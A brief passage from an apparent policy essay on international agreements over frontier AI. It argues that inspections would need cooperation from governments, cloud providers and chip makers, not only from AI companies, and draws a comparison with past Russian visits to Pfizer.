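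The companies' consent would not be enough. Daley points out that cloud providers, chip manufacturers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would all have to help carry out an agreement, and each has its own secrets. The American government was willing to allow the Russian visits to Pfizer, but the company was reluctant. With frontier AI, the government could easily be the reluctant party, since a government that regards a model's weights as a military asset may refuse to let foreigners near a data centre even if its owner would tolerate them.
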